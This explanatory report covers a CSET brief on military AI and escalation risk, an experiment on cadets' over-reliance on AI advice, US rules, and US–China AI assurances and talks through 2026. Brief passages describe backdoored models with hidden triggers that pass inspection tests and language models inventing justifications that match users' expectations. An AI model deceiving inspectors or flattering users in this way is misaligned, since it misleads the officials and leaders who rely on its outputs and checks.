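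Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was correct.

On this task, cadets were less than half as prone to over-reliance on the AI as the public. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of rounds, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These are shares of all the easier rounds, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting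 for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

The two groups' almost equal rates of rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. The researchers counted 516 easy rounds in which cadets received AI advice. That is close to the 524 expected (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9) if they included every such round, even those where the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, many of the apparent rejections came from cadets who had already answered correctly. The researchers also caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the adviser.

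Cadets also changed their answers more often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when they heard that it had not (4.6 percent). The description was unrelated to whether the advice in this experiment was right, though Kahn and colleagues take the difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it is normally sensible to prefer a tested system. A military that puts confidence labels on AI output should expect its officers to act on them, so a misleading label is worse than no label.

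The researchers say they cannot prove that training caused the difference between the cadets and the public sample. The cadets knew more about AI and were more worried about its dangers, but neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice once the analysis accounted for which group a person belonged to. Cadets also differ from other young people in how they were selected and in the careers they expect to have.

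### Senior leaders as testers

Cadets in their early twenties also differ greatly from the senior decision-makers whom Hoffman and Kim want in the test room. The cadets had two advantages, in that they had not helped to build the system and they had a picture to check. A president reading an estimate of Chinese intentions has no such picture and may have helped to build the system.

Taking part in development could make leaders either more alert or more trusting. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of over-reliance when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. A series of successful demonstrations could therefore make leaders complacent. Testers could counter this by also showing leaders the failures, including some they have to find themselves.

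Distrusting a system can do as much harm as trusting it too much. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after, in the researchers' account, rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. Leaders need to learn when a system is reliable as well as when it fails.

CSET's 2025 brief warns against giving a senior commander a language model meant to summarise reports for trained intelligence officers, because the commander lacks the background to spot its errors and omissions. Language models can make this worse by inventing justifications that match what the user expects, which can lead people to accept wrong recommendations. Involving leaders is worthwhile, but the main check on the software should be staff who know the underlying material and are free to tell the leader that the system is wrong.

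### CSET's 2025 criteria

Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, first set out three questions for commanders to ask about a decision support system, which the 2025 brief developed: whether the system's scope is well defined, whether its training data support its conclusions, and how the software and its users perform together. The first question is much like Hoffman and Kim's advice to keep to narrow questions, but it comes with a warning about systems that vendors sell as all-purpose assistants, because users will tend to push them into untested tasks.

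The main difference is when the safeguards apply. Hoffman and Kim concentrate on design, testing and the choice of questions. The CSET recommendations of 2025 deal more with what happens after a system enters service:

- Commanders authorise its use for a particular time, place and context, and adjust or end that use as conditions change.
- Operators train on it, and those involved in lethal operations pass examinations.
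- Units go through repeated certification.
- Each unit has a responsible AI officer, similar to a safety officer.
- Officers record errors and harms, ideally in a central repository.

The first of these is modelled on the US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a ship's gun that can fire on its own but that crews switch to automatic only under strict conditions. Approval that can lapse addresses the problem with confidence scores well, because someone has to check whether the original tests still apply. But the brief is about commanders running operations, not presidents in a nuclear crisis. A gun crew can also practise much more often than a cabinet can, and a repository of incidents will collect far more targeting errors than misjudgements of intent.

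### Directive 3000.09 and recent operations

US policy has no equivalent framework for these systems. The main rules on autonomy are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which governs autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons. IAPS points out that it does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action for a commander. The directive therefore applies to a drone that selects its own target but not to a program that gives an officer a list of targets. The Pentagon's general guidance on responsible AI and the ordinary rules of engagement still apply to such programs. Congress has also required a team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models.

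Weaver (2026) reported in June that President Trump had ordered the military to adopt artificial intelligence faster. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, Trump's memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon to ask, among other things, about harm from targeting recommendations produced by decision support systems. The 90 days ended in September, and any revision issued since would replace the 2023 text described here.

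A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June would go further, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would require testing against adversaries who adapt, and a repository of failures and near misses much like the one CSET proposed. It would also forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This is the clearest example so far of excluding AI from an area entirely, although the ban would not cover the targeting of nuclear weapons. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI, and the Pentagon office that would oversee the testing faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

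Meanwhile, militaries are using these systems. CNAS's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran, and that AI helped them combine intelligence, prioritise targets and assemble strike packages. It also lists Venezuela among places where militaries have used AI in operations. US Central Command reportedly used Maven to bring information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took.

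These accounts show that decision support has become part of large-scale warfare, but they omit its error rate, how many of the 13,000 targets AI had proposed, and how often officers rejected its suggestions. They also concern the choice of targets in a war that leaders had already decided to fight. Hoffman and Kim worry most about leaders using AI to judge whether an adversary is about to start a war, and the public record does not show whether American leaders have done so.

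## Assurances between the United States and China, and the report's reception

A military with excellent safeguards may still end up in a war if its rival doesn't know about them or has none of its own. In the report's executive summary, Hoffman and Kim therefore also advise the United States to clarify the safeguards it uses to limit the risks of AI in decision-making, to develop technical safeguards and best practices with other countries, and to commit to restraint in offensive operations that use or target AI where the risk of escalation is significant. They also recommend that the United States encourage China, as far as it can, to take similar precautions.

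### Assurances, confidence-building measures and binding limits

CSET's one-page summary groups all three measures as "assurances", a term that covers promises of very different strength. An assurance is a statement or demonstration that gives other states reason to believe a government is controlling a risk, and a government can give one on its own. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, for example, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

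Confidence-building measures are arrangements between states, such as notification or information-sharing, meant to prevent unintended conflict. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes them as voluntary and non-binding. A binding limit is a legal obligation, usually with a way to detect violations. For example, the New START treaty capped American and Russian strategic warheads and let each side inspect the other's bases.

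The United States can offer a unilateral assurance by clarifying its safeguards. If China joins in developing them, the work becomes a confidence-building measure. A commitment to restraint in offensive operations could take any form from a speech to a treaty, though a treaty looks unlikely now. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that the year's review conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. Perry World House nevertheless thinks that agreements on AI in the nuclear domain may have better prospects than other agreements about AI or nuclear weapons, because concern about AI has already led to modest cooperation.

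### What a government can safely disclose

Cryptographers have long assumed that an enemy will learn how a cipher works, and have kept only the key secret. Governments can similarly ask whether a military safeguard would still work if an enemy knew about it. A government can announce that no single sensor may trigger a nuclear alert, or that permission to use a system lapses every month, because knowing these rules hardly helps an enemy to defeat them. It should not publish the conditions in which a model fails, because an attacker who knows that a classifier relies on snow knows how to deceive it. Even a statement about procedure can reveal too much. If a government names the radar that must confirm each warning, the enemy learns which radar to jam.

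General statements are safe to publish, but a state without any safeguards could publish them too. Suppose, to take invented figures, that Chinese leaders think there is a 50 percent chance that an American safeguard works. If the United States would announce a working safeguard 90 percent of the time, and would make the same announcement 80 percent of the time without one, the announcement raises their estimate only to

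0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 53 percent.

If the United States instead gave a demonstration that it could fake only 20 percent of the time, their estimate would rise to 82 percent. So the assurance would do little to persuade them unless part of it were hard to fake.

### Checking a rival's software

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that no method exists for verifying whether an advanced AI model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. The paper adds that states could not realistically enforce an arms control agreement if they used today's models to help make military decisions.

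If the United States let Chinese inspectors test a warning system, they would need about 3,000 tests without a false alarm to be 95 percent confident that it gives a false alarm in fewer than one case in 1,000. They would also have to believe that the test cases resembled a real crisis, and a model with a hidden trigger could pass every test. Engineers could also install a different version after the inspectors left. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, could show without revealing the model's contents that the installed version was the one the inspectors had tested. But the inspectors would have to watch the calculation on every relevant computer, in some of the most secret rooms in the country.

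Checking people and procedures would probably work better. Observers could attend an exercise in which a crew receives an AI alarm and must consult an independent source before reporting an attack. A public law, such as the proposed American ban on using AI for nuclear launch decisions, is harder to abandon quietly than a promise in a speech, because legislators and journalists may notice. This favours American assurances over Chinese ones, since outsiders have much less access to the institutions that would expose a Chinese violation.

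Joint work on safeguards avoids some of these difficulties because each side can apply a shared method to its own systems in private. Both gain if neither has a warning system that mistakes a flock of birds for missiles. But many methods would also improve weapons. Training that keeps a warning model accurate when someone jams its sensors might also help a missile find its target despite jamming. It seems safer to begin with definitions of an incident, procedures for reporting one, and tests for false nuclear alarms, because these add little to anyone's ability to attack.

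### Restraint against useful targets

The call for restraint asks the most of a military, because an opponent's AI may be a very good target. Hoffman and Kim limit it to cases with significant escalation risks, which makes it partly a matter of self-interest. Let *G* be the military gain from disabling a system, *q* the chance that the attack causes escalation, and *L* the loss if it does. The attack is worthwhile only if

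*G* > *q* × *L*.

If *L* is 200 times as large as *G*, a 0.5 percent chance of escalation makes the attack a bad idea. Few planners could estimate *q* that precisely for an attack on unfamiliar software, so they have a reason to hold back regardless of what China does.

This works well for a system that warns of nuclear attack, because a state that is not planning a nuclear strike gains little by disabling one, and the possible loss is enormous. It works badly for targeting software like Maven, because disabling that might save thousands of soldiers, and the victim might see it as an ordinary act of war. Neither military is likely to give up such an option, and each seems to have little reason to do so if the war has already begun.

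The two kinds of target are not always easy to tell apart, because conventional and nuclear forces may share command systems. Publishing a list of forbidden targets would reveal to an enemy which systems matter most. It would also tempt a government to route nuclear warnings through a conventional headquarters to protect that headquarters. Each side could avoid these problems by keeping its list private and requiring a senior leader to approve any exception, but then the other side would have no assurance.

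Spying also complicates assurances, because a state that discovers an intruder in its systems can deliberately escalate even if the intruder only wanted information. A promise not to disrupt nuclear warning systems would therefore leave much of the danger in place unless it also banned breaking into them. Intelligence agencies would resist such a ban, and their compliance would be hard to verify.

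In 2022 the United States unilaterally gave up destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, which leave debris that other countries can track. China voted against a UN resolution that urged all states to do the same. Restraint in attacks on software would be harder to observe, so there is little reason to expect China to copy it merely because the United States went first.

### The CNAS proposals of 2021 and 2023

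Several measures proposed in *AI and International Stability*, published by the Center for a New American Security in 2021, would be easier to check. Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military vehicles, modelled on the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. They also discussed marking such vehicles, keeping them out of agreed areas, requiring strict human control over nuclear launches and banning uncrewed platforms from carrying nuclear weapons. For example, a rival could see whether a drone had entered a forbidden area without knowing anything about its software.

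These measures, however, mostly concern machines that move or shoot. Marking a drone, for example, does not prevent a mistaken estimate in a president's briefing. Hoffman and Kim chose the more neglected problem, but outsiders can observe much less of it. The two sets of proposals complement each other fairly well and overlap on testing standards and safety practices.

A later CNAS report (July 2023) focuses on the United States and China. It describes five pathways by which military AI could undermine stability and weighs three categories of options for managing the risks. Besides norms and diplomacy, it recommends restricting China's development of military AI, a measure absent from the CSET summaries. Export controls may leave China with less capable systems, but they can make diplomacy harder, because a government that believes its rival wants to hold it back has less reason to discuss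 its weaknesses.

CNAS's *U.S. and China Can Show World Leadership by Safeguarding Military AI* (2023), published in the same month as Hoffman and Kim's brief, also urged both countries to move beyond unilateral statements and begin developing shared confidence-building measures. Another CNAS commentary, published in June 2023, called nuclear command and control a wise place to start but found little sign that China wanted to cooperate further.

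### Chinese scholars on escalation

Chinese experts worry about the same dangers. In *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict? PRC Scholars Think So* (2024), CSET research fellow Sam Bresnick reviewed more than 50 Chinese-language articles on AI and warfare. The scholars who wrote them fear that AI could speed up fighting until leaders lose control of it, and that untrustworthy or vulnerable systems could cause misjudgements. Some of this closely resembles American writing. CNAS notes that Chinese scholars describe a battlefield "singularity", when combat becomes too fast for people to follow, and that some Americans call much the same thing "hyperwar".

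The Chinese government has acknowledged such risks too. In a 2021 position paper quoted by Lonergan, it warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts.

None of this shows that China would reciprocate American restraint. The scholars do not decide policy, and an officer who thinks that AI will make war faster might want either an agreement to slow it down or a faster system before the Americans get one. The PLA's requests for AI that would help with strategic decisions suggest that the second response has plenty of support. Bresnick's review is better evidence that the two sides could hold a useful conversation, because Chinese participants would already understand the problem.

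### Government statements from 2023 to early 2026

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, a month before Hoffman and Kim's brief appeared, so the brief cannot have inspired it. The declaration is not legally binding, and more than 50 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China had not. Much of it resembles Hoffman and Kim's advice, including its calls for well-defined uses for each system, testing, and training so that users understand a system's limits. Both the declaration and the draft text from UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons refer to automation bias, according to Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*.

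The first version called for human control over all actions critical to informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States dropped this passage from the version that states endorsed in November 2023. Its reference to "informing" decisions covered warning and assessment, where Hoffman and Kim expect AI to cause much of its harm.

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed, in words Lonergan quotes, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Some American analysts had doubted that China would give this assurance. It came two years after the United States made its own promise, which is consistent with Hoffman and Kim's hope that American leadership would encourage China, but does not prove that it did. The joint statement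 was narrower than the American promise, because it would not rule out a president deciding alone to launch missiles in response to an AI system's false report of an attack.

Wider international meetings achieved less. China joined a general call to action at the first summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague in 2023, but did not support the more detailed document from the second, in Seoul in 2024. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain and asked states for their views. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China were not among them.

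### The 2026 dialogue and incident channel

Direct contacts resumed in 2026. Xi and President Trump agreed in May to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* by CISS, a security centre at Tsinghua University. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two governments held the first round in September as part of their trade consultations.

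Also in September, American and Chinese security experts in an unofficial dialogue described a scenario very close to Hoffman and Kim's accidental route. They warned that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network and leave leaders only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that the group's work helps inform official discussions.

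Xi visited Washington the following week. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments promised, in separate announcements, further exchanges on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, although the White House used the term "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* adds that the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

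The channel is the clearest example so far of an AI confidence-building measure between the two countries. Lonergan points out that neither it nor the dialogue has any means of verification or enforcement. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

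Brookings distinguishes measures that make an AI crisis less likely from those that limit the harm once one has begun. The channel mainly does the latter. If an American cyber operation spread further than planned, a prompt message might persuade Chinese leaders to investigate before retaliating. But a state that had attacked on purpose could send the same message, so the sender would have to support it with a step that a deliberate attacker would be unlikely to take, such as ending the operation or helping to repair the damage. The channel also works only if the other side answers. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

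The channel is much less useful when a government discovers that one of its systems has been compromised. A government that finds an intruder in its warning system will not want to reveal that the system is unreliable, and the intruder will not want to admit the intrusion.

The dialogue moved closer to Hoffman and Kim's second recommendation on 10 November, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports the speech and also says that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Testing commercial models before release could help militaries that buy them, but it would not show how a model performs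 inside a headquarters.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), quotes him describing the agreement once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering only "major military actions". The first description would include a drone's choice of a single target, but the second might not. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

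Either way, it would do little to address Hoffman and Kim's main concern, because human leaders can make every important decision in all three of their routes to escalation. A promise about the quality of those leaders' information, such as a commitment to confirm any AI warning with an independent source, would address the concern more directly.

In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?", 2026) still described the dialogue's second round as due that month. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

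### Reception of the report

Nothing in these official statements indicates that Hoffman and Kim influenced them. Their brief's reception is easier to trace in research, where it seems to have been cited more than debated. The language-model study by Rivera and colleagues, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), describes it in one sentence as a work on the opportunities and risks of military AI that focuses on American and Chinese views of how AI could improve decisions. Elbaum and Panter list it in their references, along with Bresnick's article.

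*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compares human players with language models in a wargame. Its introduction cites the brief for the benefits that states seek from AI, although the brief is mainly about escalation, and cites Rivera and colleagues for the risk of unintentional escalation. All three papers report experiments with language models, but none tests the three routes.

The most relevant criticism comes from CSIS and concerns research on AI and instability in general. CSIS objects that researchers had explored claims in this area only through literature reviews, alternative scenarios and wargames that illustrate a problem without testing a strategy. This fairly describes Hoffman and Kim's method, which uses scenarios to show how escalation could happen but doesn't estimate how often it would. CSIS ran its own crisis simulations partly to address this objection, but they were only a small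 start.
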